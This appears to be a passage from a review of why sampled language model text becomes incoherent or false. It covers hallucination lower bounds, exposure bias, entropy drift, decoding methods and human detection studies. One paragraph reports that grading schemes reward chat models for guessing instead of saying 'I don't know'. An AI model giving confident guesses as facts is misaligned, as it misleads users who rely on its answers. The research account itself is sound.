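Truncation did not stop GPT-2 from contradicting itself about the depth of a submarine, even when it chose between only two tokens at each step. Another argument attributes errors like this to how training averages the loss. Training lowers the average log-loss, which weights every token equally. In an invented 200-token biography of an army captain, if a better grasp of English grammar lowers the loss by half a nat at 180 of the tokens, the average falls by 0.45 nats. Now suppose that the captain's rank matters at only one token, the word after "promoted to". A model that uses the rank can put nearly all its probability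 on "major", while one that doesn't must spread it evenly over five ranks. Using the rank lowers the loss at that token by ln 5, or 1.6 nats, which lowers the average by only 0.008 nats. The improvement in grammar therefore reduces the average loss about 56 times as much as using the rank does.

Training repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that lowers its average prediction error fastest. The model should therefore first learn patterns that greatly reduce error at nearly every token, and only later those that slightly reduce error on rare tokens. Readers weigh errors differently, since one impossible promotion can discredit a whole biography even when its sentences are grammatical.

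An extreme case appears in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Give it "She lost it and was completely out of" and then the same words beginning with "He". In both cases the model has only "out of" to go on, so it must give "her mind" the same probability, q, both times. If "his mind" gets the rest, the error rate over the two sentences is

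½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever q is. A model that could use the first word would save about 0.69 nats (ln 2) on one word out of ten, a modest gain on the average for an error that any reader would notice.

GPT-2 has no such hard limit, because its context is far longer. But a word can be in the context without influencing the prediction as it should. Finlayson and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2022), who found that language models did not use distant context effectively.

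The argument from averaged loss assumes that training ends, or the model runs out of capacity, before the model learns to predict the rare tokens. It predicts the order in which a model learns but implies no limit on what it can learn. Once a model has mastered grammar, it can reduce its loss further mostly by learning rarer and more distant connections, so larger models trained for longer should become more consistent. That agrees with Dou and colleagues' finding that incoherent and commonsense errors fell as models grew, though self-contradictions rose over the same range.

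A model cannot learn to predict some rare tokens, however long it trains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, separate recurring regularities, such as grammar, from details that lack repeated support in the training data. A model can avoid errors on the regularities, but some errors on one-off details are unavoidable. Captain Dall's promotion follows a regularity, because the order of army ranks appears in many documents, while his date of birth would be a one-off detail if he had existed.

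### Starting without a prompt

So far the arguments apply to any generated text. An unconditional sample has a further handicap, since the model must also produce the subject, the genre and the facts. One way to picture this is to treat the model as a mixture of many kinds of document:

p(text) = Σ p(kind) × p(text | kind)

Suppose there are only two kinds of document, recipes and news reports, and they are equally common. If the sample begins with "The", which is about equally common in both, the odds do not change. If the word "butter" then appears, and it is 50 times as common in recipes, the probability of a recipe rises from 50% to 98%. In a perfect model, a few more words would make a recipe almost certain, and the sample would stay a recipe to the end. In a weaker model, some probability remains on other kinds of document, and any later word can be drawn from one of them. GPT-2's cake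 recipe turned into a description of a card with kittens on it in this way, even though its prompt was a real recipe.

The same difficulty exists within a single subject. A reporter writing about a fire can check each sentence against notes, but the model has only the text so far. If a sample places the fire in Leeds and an unlucky draw later moves it to Bradford, both cities are in the context. Nothing outside the text shows which one was the mistake, and the model may continue from either.

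A headline such as "Fire closes Leeds market for a month" establishes the genre, event, place and length of the closure before the model samples its first token. A person wrote the headline, so its details are consistent with each other, and they influence every later step. The model still has to produce details that the headline leaves out, such as the cause of the fire and the name of the market's manager.

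Some theory supports the idea that more context keeps a text on its subject. In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) analyzed a model with a single layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a model weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They defined a topic as a set of priorities among tokens and trained the model on two topics at once. This model can leave the topic of its input only if some low-priority token occurs in the input more often than every token of the highest priority. This becomes vanishingly unlikely in a long input dominated by high-priority tokens. In simulations with inputs of 4 to 512 tokens, topic changes became rarer as the inputs grew.

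They then tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 on 100 research papers from March 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model continued an abstract from its first 10 to 150 words, once with excerpts from that paper alone and once with excerpts from an unrelated paper added. The two continuations were more alike when the opening was longer, meaning the unrelated material had less influence.

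This evidence applies only partly to unconditional samples. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez used greedy decoding in the theory and a temperature of zero in the experiment, so neither included the random draws that can make a sample drift from its subject. The openings were also written by humans. A long context that the model has written itself, and that mentions both Leeds and Bradford, may not stabilize the text in the same way.

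A missing prompt doesn't guarantee incoherence either. The models that Kwon and Zou tested in 2026 wrote mostly coherent text from prompts that named no subject, so a missing prompt matters less as models improve. A prompt can also make text less accurate. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. A made-up headline has the same effect, because a faithful continuation must be false.

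### Facts that appear once

A language model would still invent facts even if it stayed on its subject and never contradicted itself. Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a base model generating text without a prompt must hallucinate at some minimum rate.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Their conditions favor the model. The world does not change, every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and the documents are independent draws from the same source. They also assume that false statements of this type greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training data gives no hint about which unseen statements are true.

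The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to pieces of information. If a model is calibrated, the pieces of information it gives a certain probability occur, on average, with that probability in the source of the training text.

Suppose a training set contains one million statements of arbitrary facts, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the set.

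1. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much is still unseen. Here it is 20%, so about one in five further statements from the same source would contain a fact absent from the training set.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% of its output to statements it has never seen.
3. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous.
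4. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. In the example, if false statements outnumber facts by a million to one and the model is perfectly calibrated, the last two terms subtract only 0.7 percentage points, and the model hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its factual statements.

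Kalai and colleagues give a short argument in their 2025 paper for why a base model should be calibrated. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the outputs above some chosen probability threshold, then multiplying those outputs' probabilities by some common factor and rescaling the rest would lower the log-loss. Training is designed to find exactly this kind of improvement, so a well-trained model should have little left to gain from it. The paper also reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training and less so after later stages.

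The 2025 paper extends the theorem to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". It does so by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to label statements as valid or as errors when half of the examples are true training statements and half are random errors. Any language model can do this by calling a statement valid if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that, apart from small correction terms,

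error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when labeling

Both tasks are hard for facts such as birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern links the date to the name. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A chat model also failed on an obscure birthday. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

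News is full of facts like these. The table applies the theory to details that a generated report might contain.

| Detail in a news report | Likely support in the training data | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a head of government | Thousands of documents | No statistical need to invent it |
| Name of a bystander at a fire | Perhaps one article | Invention likely |
| Date of a national election | Many documents | No statistical need to invent it |
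| Date of a village council meeting | One notice or none | Invention likely |
| A neighbor's remark about the noise | One article, in exactly those words | Invention almost certain |
| The percentage change between two figures | Follows from a rule | An error here is a failure of arithmetic |

Quotations are the clearest case, because there is practically no limit to what a neighbor might plausibly have said. A remark in a news agency story can appear many times because many outlets reprint it, but developers often remove duplicates from training data. The training data doesn't cover events after it ends, so GPT-2 had to guess any details it supplied about them.

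The theorem does not cover every falsehood in the samples. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, because most of these appear in several places. They also exclude statements that conflict with a document given to the model, since a program could in principle check for such conflicts and discard those statements. By the same reasoning, the theorem does not imply that a text will contradict itself. It predicts inventions like Captain Dall's birth in 1829, but his promotion to a lower rank needs one of the earlier explanations.

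### Whether invention is unavoidable

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* sounds broader than the result. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and critics and supporters have since examined several ways to avoid it.

More data is one possible way around the lower bound on hallucination. In the weaker version of the 2023 result, which drops one of the assumptions about unseen facts, the bound shrinks as the training set grows and eventually becomes uninformative. Das and Srivastava (2026) closed this gap in *Innovation*. They measure how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Under the same assumptions, innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, so a model could innovate without ever hallucinating only by luck. Neither more data nor giving up calibration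 helps unless the model also stops innovating.

This result depends on an unusual definition of truth. Das and Srivastava, like Kalai and Vempala, define a fact as a statement that the source of the training data could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it is true. The framework also gives the model no way to infer one unseen fact from others. Real facts are often partly predictable, and Kalai and Vempala concede that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day.

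*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a suitable algorithm and enough good data can make the probability of a hallucination negligible. It mainly disputes a different claim, that computability theory makes hallucination inevitable because any model must fail on some of infinitely many possible inputs. Even infinitely many failures matter little if users almost never type the inputs that cause them. The argument shows that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exists, but not that anyone could assemble it. This gap is serious for one-off facts because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, a constant fraction of items in many natural collections appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

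The more practical way to avoid hallucination is to answer fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of human text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues think chat models still hallucinate partly because of how they are graded. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scored better on average.

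Admitting ignorance is more natural when answering a question than when writing a news article. A chat model can reply that it does not know who manages the market in Leeds. But a base model continuing a report about the fire has learned from articles that name and quote managers, and whose writers almost never say that they don't know something.

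## Measurements of generated text against human text

If a model's probabilities matched those of human writers, text it produced by pure sampling would have the same average perplexity under that model as human text. Any gap between the two is a sign of error, and the gap's direction and growth suggest the cause. Several groups have measured this gap by having models write thousands of passages.

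### Too predictable or too surprising

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) to generate 5,000 passages with each decoding method. Generation stopped at an end-of-document marker or after 200 tokens. Unless they note otherwise, each passage continued the first 1 to 40 tokens of a WebText page that was not in GPT-2's training data.

In the table, a passage "ends in a loop" if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times. Self-BLEU measures how many short phrases a passage shares with other passages from the same method, so a higher score means less variety. HUSE combines human and statistical judgments, and a higher score is better.

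| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.94 |
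| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.97 |

The inverse of a perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to each token. This is about 8% for human text and 68% for beam search, so most of the words in the beam search text were predictable to GPT-2. Given a first sentence about whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia, beam search produced text that repeatedly said the number of stranded whales had risen by more than 50 percent.

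Repetition loops reinforce themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, GPT-2 gives it a higher probability of appearing again. This held for nearly every phrase they tested, including random ones, so a method that always prefers likely text cannot escape the loop. The apparent improvement from widening the beam comes mainly from shorter passages. With a beam width of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large's highest-scoring continuation of the unicorn prompt was to stop immediately.

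Pure sampling errs in the opposite direction, as the tail explanation predicts. Its typical token had a probability of 4.4%, roughly half the figure for human text, and it used rare words somewhat too often. The whale story became a warning from the "Australian Food Safety Authority" about a migration of "umidauda", a word that does not exist.

Top-k sampling with k = 40, the setting used for the well-known GPT-2 samples, produced text with about half the perplexity of human writing. The text seldom got stuck in loops, but its passages resembled one another more than human passages do. Nucleus sampling came close to the human figures on every measure, although its whale story also went wrong, drifting from whales to birds.

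A perplexity near 12.38 does not prove much by itself, because setting the temperature somewhere between 0.9 and 1 would match it exactly. An average can also hide very predictable passages that offset very unpredictable ones, and Holtzman and colleagues saw signs of this in top-k sampling with large values of k.

HUSE is meant to catch such cases. Twenty people rated how typical each passage seemed, with 200 passages per method. A simple classifier then labeled each passage as human or machine using only that rating and the probability the model gave the text. A HUSE score near 1 means the classifier did little better than guessing, and a score near 0 means it was nearly always right. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, and top-k sampling with k = 40 scored 0.19.

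Truncated sampling gives zero probability to many words that people do use, which makes human text trivially easy to pick out and would have pushed the HUSE scores for these methods close to 0. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the untruncated distribution back in before computing HUSE, so the 0.97 is the score for this mixture rather than for nucleus sampling as people use it.

### News articles and the effect of length

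Most of those passages continued a very short piece of human text. GROVER, the news model, allows a cleaner test of what a prompt contributes, because it was trained on some articles with their source, date, authors and headline and on others with only the body. The training program removed all of this metadata in 35% of cases, so GROVER had many examples from which to learn to write without a prompt.

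The metadata lowered perplexity only slightly, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. For the largest GROVER, which had a perplexity of 8.7 with metadata, this raises the typical probability of a token by at most about a tenth. The kind of training text mattered far more. The two smaller GPT-2 models that Zellers and colleagues tested had perplexities over 5 points higher than GROVER models of the same size, possibly because GPT-2's training data, WebText, includes so much that is not news.

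A headline may matter more when a model writes an article than the small effect of the metadata suggests. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so gains on a few important ones barely change it. The test also uses human-written articles, whose opening sentences soon give the model the same information as the headline. When GROVER writes the article itself, it has no human-written opening to draw on, and the headline may be the only consistent statement of the subject.

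In a second measurement, Zellers and colleagues computed the perplexity of GROVER's text at each position in the article. Text sampled without truncation had a higher perplexity than human text, and the gap widened as the articles went on. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 lowered the perplexity and limited its growth, though truncation leaves statistical traces of its own.

The widening gap suggests that something accumulates, since a tail of fixed size would explain only a constant gap. Zellers and colleagues attribute the widening to exposure bias.

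### Whether errors accumulate

The worry about exposure bias is that a small error puts a model in a context unlike any in its training data, and the model errs more often from then on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) borrows a way to put limits on this damage from research on machines that learn by imitation, such as a program that learns to drive by copying a human driver.

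Let ε be the model's average error per token when the context is human text, and let T be the number of tokens it writes. The regret is the total error over a text that the model writes by itself, compared with a perfect writer, or oracle. Then

Tε ≤ regret ≤ T²ε

At the lower limit, the model's own text is as easy to continue as human text, so its error rate stays at ε per token and the expected number of errors in T tokens is Tε. At the upper limit, a single mistake makes every later token wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the chances for each token, which is Tε. Since a text of T tokens can contain at most T errors, the expected number is at most T²ε. With ε at 0.1% and a text of 500 tokens, the expected number of errors lies between 0.5 and 250.

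The range is so wide that finding where a real model falls requires an experiment. The lower limit is also an assumption, since a model could in principle continue its own text more accurately than human text. The upper limit relies on counting at most one error per token, but Arora and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between the oracle's probability for a token and the model's, which has no maximum.

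One study tested the smallest GPT-2 on 20,000 prompts, each the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia excerpt, and generated up to 512 tokens of text. Because no perfect writer was available to serve as the oracle, the study used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the text's length. Perplexity on human text was a poor predictor of this growth, because it correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997) but only loosely with the error in generated text (0.40).

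"Near-quadratic" describes the shape of the curve, not its height. Arora and colleagues also report the excess error, the percentage by which the total error exceeds the lower limit, Tε. For pure sampling it was 39%, which puts the total at 1.39 times the lower limit. For a text of 512 tokens, the upper limit is 512 times the lower one, so GPT-2's errors did accumulate, but far more slowly than the worst case allows.

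Among the decoding methods, beam search had the most excess error, at 70%, followed by greedy decoding at 61%, nucleus sampling with p = 0.94 at 49%, and then pure sampling. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 had the least, at 25%, even though it makes unlikely tokens more likely than pure sampling does. If unlikely tokens were the main source of accumulating error, this setting should have had the most.

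Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model from following its most likely path into a loop. They consider the text at temperature 1.2 the most coherent, and it repeats itself least. But in their example, the Union general Ulysses Grant is held prisoner by the Union Army after "the Battle of Camp Amish". Their quality measures count repetition and vocabulary, and nonsensical text can score well on both. The oracle may add to the problem because it is also a GPT-2 model. In a nonsensical context, both models may spread probability over many possible next words, and the small difference between their predictions would be counted as a small error.

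He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested more directly whether a model's own text harms what it writes next. If it does, replacing that text with human writing should improve the continuation. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by another 20 to 60 tokens written either by a person or by the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens by pure sampling. They avoided truncation because it would have improved the model's own text and so hidden the effect.

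Human-written context helped very little, improving automatic quality scores by about 1% at most. Crowd workers rated the continuations from 0 to 5 for quality before they saw the context, and then for consistency with it.

| Length of the added text | Quality after human text | Quality after model text | Consistency after human text | Consistency after model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
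| 40 tokens | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 tokens | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The loss was about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency, and neither grew with length. He et al. repeated the automatic tests with up to 100 tokens of added text and got similar results.

He and colleagues also deliberately damaged the context. Replacing 30% of the tokens in human text with random ones lowered quality by around 10%. Shuffling the words lowered it by 6% to 10%, but the drop was smaller once the model had written for a while after the shuffled passage, an effect they call self-recovery. Even after a long string of random words, the model returned to grammatical English, writing that a party official had died "of mild cancer of the left foot".

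That sentence also shows what the experiment could miss, because the model recovered its grammar but not its sense. In another sample, the model continued its own biography of Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, by having him fly Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. A rater who sees 20 tokens of such text may find it acceptable. Contradictions like Captain Dall's promotion appear only over longer stretches, and most of the tests used fewer than 100 tokens of context.

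The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Arora and colleagues found that excess error grew roughly in proportion to length. If it reaches 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% over the first 60. Raters whose average scores varied by around 2% from one batch to the next could easily miss a trend that small. The studies also used different measures: a logarithmic ratio gives great weight to rare, severe failures, while an average rating on a scale of 0 to 5 barely changes because of them. He and colleagues give good evidence that GPT-2-era models did not collapse within a paragraph. The evidence from Arora and colleagues that the damage grew over a page is weaker because of their oracle.

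Later work has applied the same idea to distillation, which partly solves the problem with the oracle. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so the teacher's probabilities are the target. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a modified form of Arora and colleagues' excess error for students trained this way. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared a student's accumulated error on reference text with its error on its own text, using 1,000 examples longer than 100 tokens, and found that the gap grew with length. That student handled images as well as text, so the result is only indirect evidence about news or stories.

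Theorists still disagree about whether a model can recover from a mistake. According to a popular argument that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2023, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), this estimate is accurate only if errors are independent, and they are not, because each token depends on the text the model has already written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, bases its account of declining quality on the assumption that later tokens never repair an earlier error.

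Both positions can be right. Self-recovery means that the next sentence need not be worse than the last, but the false sentence stays in the article, and a reader who checks the whole article will find it. In news, that error matters more than the recovered grammar, because one invented victim discredits a report.

### Entropy drift

Researchers can also look for accumulating error without an oracle or raters by tracking a model's entropy as it generates text. Entropy at a given step is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and its exponential is roughly the number of plausible choices. Human text is about equally predictable throughout, or becomes slightly easier to predict as a document goes on. A good model's own text should be equally steady.

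Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that the entropy of language models' text rises as they generate more of it. They started GPT-2 from points in real text, let it write by pure sampling, and measured the entropy at each step over more than 500 generations. GPT-2's perplexity on human text was 23.7. By step 700 of its own text, the effective number of choices had risen to 61.2. It also rose for three other models, by varying amounts. An older kind of network trained on newspaper text went from 58.3 to 93.1, while a model with GPT-2's general design, trained on a smaller collection of news, went only from 28.1 to 34.7. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's validation data, so the researchers used a few *New York Times* articles instead.

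A model with a low average loss on human text can still drift into incoherence when it generates its own. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that writes perfectly but has a 1 in T chance at each step of switching permanently to random words. For a large T, its loss on human text would barely rise, but most of its samples of T tokens would end in gibberish. They proved that, in the worst case, the gap between a model's loss and the entropy of its own text can grow with the square root of the text's length. For realistic models, this bound allows almost any amount of drift, so it doesn't predict how much will occur.

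One method partly corrects incoherence in generated text. Before choosing a word, the program checks how uncertain the model would be at the next step, and lowers the probability of words that lead to high uncertainty. This cut the perplexity of an older network's text by almost 20 points over long passages. With the same correction, a newer model wrote shorter, plainer text. Without it, the model's description of a games company had run on into unrelated firms and ended with a different company in another city.

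In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models drift less. They used four families of base models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, the most recent being Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a programming solution and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind.

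Entropy rose with length in every model family. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. A tenfold increase in model size cut the gap between entropy and loss by about a quarter in the newer families but made almost no difference in the older ones, Llama 2 and Pythia. For code, the same increase cut the gap by about half in the newer families and by over a third in the older ones.

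Cao and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple model of rare words. Suppose that a generator works normally until it draws a token that it saw only once in training, and then derails for the rest of the text. If the chance of derailing at each step is small, average entropy rises in a straight line and the total excess grows with the square of the length, the same shape as in Arora and colleagues' experiment. What matters, then, is how quickly more training data reduces that chance. In collections where the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance shrinks as

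(number of training tokens)^(1/α − 1)

For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times the data roughly halves the chance of derailing. For English text, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, so more data brings in new rare words nearly as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. The share of items seen once also sets Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on invented facts, and it falls slowly for the same reason.

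The predictions fit the measurements fairly well, but with only three datasets, many other theories might fit too. Self-recovery shows that real models do not derail permanently at the first unfamiliar word. The developers of three of the four model families have not published full training details. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families drift less partly because of better-selected data late in training, rather than because of their size.

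A larger model makes better predictions from the start and then gets worse at a rate similar to a smaller model's, so the result does not mean that large models write as badly as small ones.

Rising entropy affects the quality of the writing. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts generated by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by entropy. The medium-entropy excerpts were mostly good. The high-entropy ones were incoherent, including one about "autoimmune syrups" with fruit on the rocks. The low-entropy ones were repetitive lists and near-copies of training text, including an accurate summary of an episode of *The Office*. Low entropy is a less reliable sign of a problem than high entropy, because it can mean that the model has memorized something true.

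### Why chat systems seldom break down

Chat systems write several orderly pages at a time, although even a 72-billion-parameter model drifts. They differ from a purely sampled base model in their prompts, decoding, size and later training, and the experiments allow a rough estimate of each difference's effect.

A prompt keeps the text on a subject but does not stop drift. Cao and colleagues' base models drifted even after 128 tokens of excellent human-written prompt. A prompt also reduces variety, but mostly variety that the user did not want. For example, someone who asks for a report on a flood does not want the recipes that a model might write without a prompt.

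Decoding does more for stability. Lowering the temperature below 1 reduced entropy for all the base models in these tests, and the temperature that brought entropy back in line with the loss was similar for small and large models. This may explain why people still use about as much truncation with large models as they did with GPT-2. Stronger truncation and lower temperatures also reduce variety, as Holtzman and colleagues found using Self-BLEU, where a higher score means the texts are more alike. Human passages scored 0.31, nucleus sampling 0.32, and top-k with k = 40 scored 0.39, or 0.44 with a temperature of 0.7. The ordering was similar for unconditional samples, where the usual settings of top-k and temperature made texts too alike and nucleus sampling with p of 0.9 or more stayed close to the human level. Light truncation therefore removes most of the nonsense with little loss of variety.

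Scale improves each prediction, and therefore the facts, the grammar and the links between sentences. It is the only one of the four that does not reduce variety, since a larger model usually covers the range of human writing better. But it has little effect on drift in ordinary prose.

Cao and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that this later training, or post-training, also lowers entropy. It made the largest models less uncertain than their loss on human text warranted. Llama 3 was an exception. The gap between its entropy and its loss appeared to grow after instruction tuning, though Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software split its text into tokens.

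Post-training also raised the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues treat this as a drop in diversity, because a model that assigns human writing a lower probability covers less of it. This measure is reasonable but indirect. A model trained to answer questions politely will predict a Wikipedia article or a short story less well simply because its style has changed, even if its answers vary a great deal. Still, the overshoot fits the loops that Kwon and Zou found in text from recent models with almost no prompt. Developers seem to have reduced the incoherence of pure sampling but introduced a milder form of the repetition seen in beam search.

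Lower-entropy decoding and post-training probably do the most to prevent incoherence in prose, while prompts and scale do more for its relevance and accuracy. The evidence comes from open models released by 2024, because the test requires a model's full probabilities, which companies rarely provide for closed systems.

The drop in variety may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a program could correct the entropy of generated text without raising the model's loss on human text. The program would extend Braverman and colleagues' one-step check, adjusting each candidate token according to how uncertain the model would be over the rest of the text. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict this future uncertainty accurately. As described, the procedure is far too slow to use because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary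 at every position in the text.

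## Experiments with ordinary readers

Someone reading a news site cannot measure entropy or excess error. To test what such readers notice, researchers show people a mix of human-written and machine-written texts and ask which are which. They usually report detection accuracy, the share of texts that people label correctly. When half the texts are machine-written, guessing gives 50%, and so does answering "human" every time.

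### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy depends on sensitivity, which is how differently a reader responds to the two kinds of text, and on bias, which is a readiness to give one answer whatever the text. Suppose a reader calls 75% of human-written texts "human" but also calls 70% of machine-written texts "human". She is right about 75% of the first group and 30% of the second, so on an even mixture she scores 52.5%. Someone who looked only at the human-written texts would think her a good judge. For an even mixture,

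accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of human texts called "human" − share of machine texts called "human")

so only the difference between the two shares counts, and bias cancels out. In an uneven mixture it does not. The table shows four invented readers.

| Reader | Human texts called "human" | Machine texts called "human" | Accuracy if half the texts are machine-written | Accuracy if 98% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
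| Trusting | 75% | 70% | 52.5% | 30.9% |
| Suspicious | 30% | 25% | 52.5% | 74.1% |
| Always answers "machine" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| Perceptive | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The trusting and suspicious readers are equally bad at telling the texts apart, but on the uneven mixture one appears to be very bad at it and the other fairly good.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

For the GPT-3 paper's news experiments, Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 newser.com articles, which averaged 215 words. Eight models of different sizes each wrote articles for every title. A program kept whichever of five attempts was closest in length to the real article, so nobody picked the samples for quality. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles. Each person read 25 articles, about half of them machine-written, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by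 a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The accuracy figures exclude the middle answer, "I don't know".

Brown and colleagues also ran the quiz with a deliberately bad model to check that people were paying attention. The model had 160 million parameters, received no context and sampled with extra randomness, which makes its output similar to GPT-2's unconditional samples.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
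|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

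Untrained people could therefore easily recognize incoherent text, and their accuracy fell somewhat unevenly as the models grew. Brown and colleagues then repeated the test with 12 longer world news articles from Reuters and GPT-3 versions averaging about 500 words. Accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3 (interval 48–57%) and 88% for the control.

Accuracy varied widely between articles. Only 12% of readers correctly identified GPT-3's report of a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written, while 61% identified its story about an actor's promise to wear the same tuxedo all season. Roughly 40 people saw the church article, and if they had been guessing at random, a result as low as 12% would almost never occur, so something in the article misled them.

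Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared how well readers could recognize stories, local news and recipes written by GPT-2 and GPT-3. They recruited 780 crowd workers, 130 for each combination of model and genre, and gave each worker five texts of about a hundred words. Overall accuracy was 58% for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3. For news alone, it was 57% and 51%. Later researchers often cite the drop as evidence that better models are harder to recognize. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* does so when introducing a similar experiment on Japanese text.

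Clark and colleagues also tried three kinds of brief training on new workers, with GPT-3 as the only model. One group read detailed instructions. Another guessed the source of three example texts and then saw the answers with explanations. A third compared human and machine continuations of the same opening. The group trained on examples with explanations did best, at 55% accuracy, and no method gave a significant improvement across all three genres. Because the training lasted only a few minutes, the experiment is a weak test of whether people can learn the skill.

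### Fragments from six newer models

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, reported 2,318 judgments of news fragments by 1,054 people. The machine-written fragments came from six models dating from 2022 to 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open models LLaMA-2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Participants answered with three sliders. One ran from "certainly machine" (0) to "certainly human" (100), another ran from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", and the third showed how well they knew the topic. The separate sliders let participants call a text machine-written but true, which a choice between "real" and "fake" would not allow.

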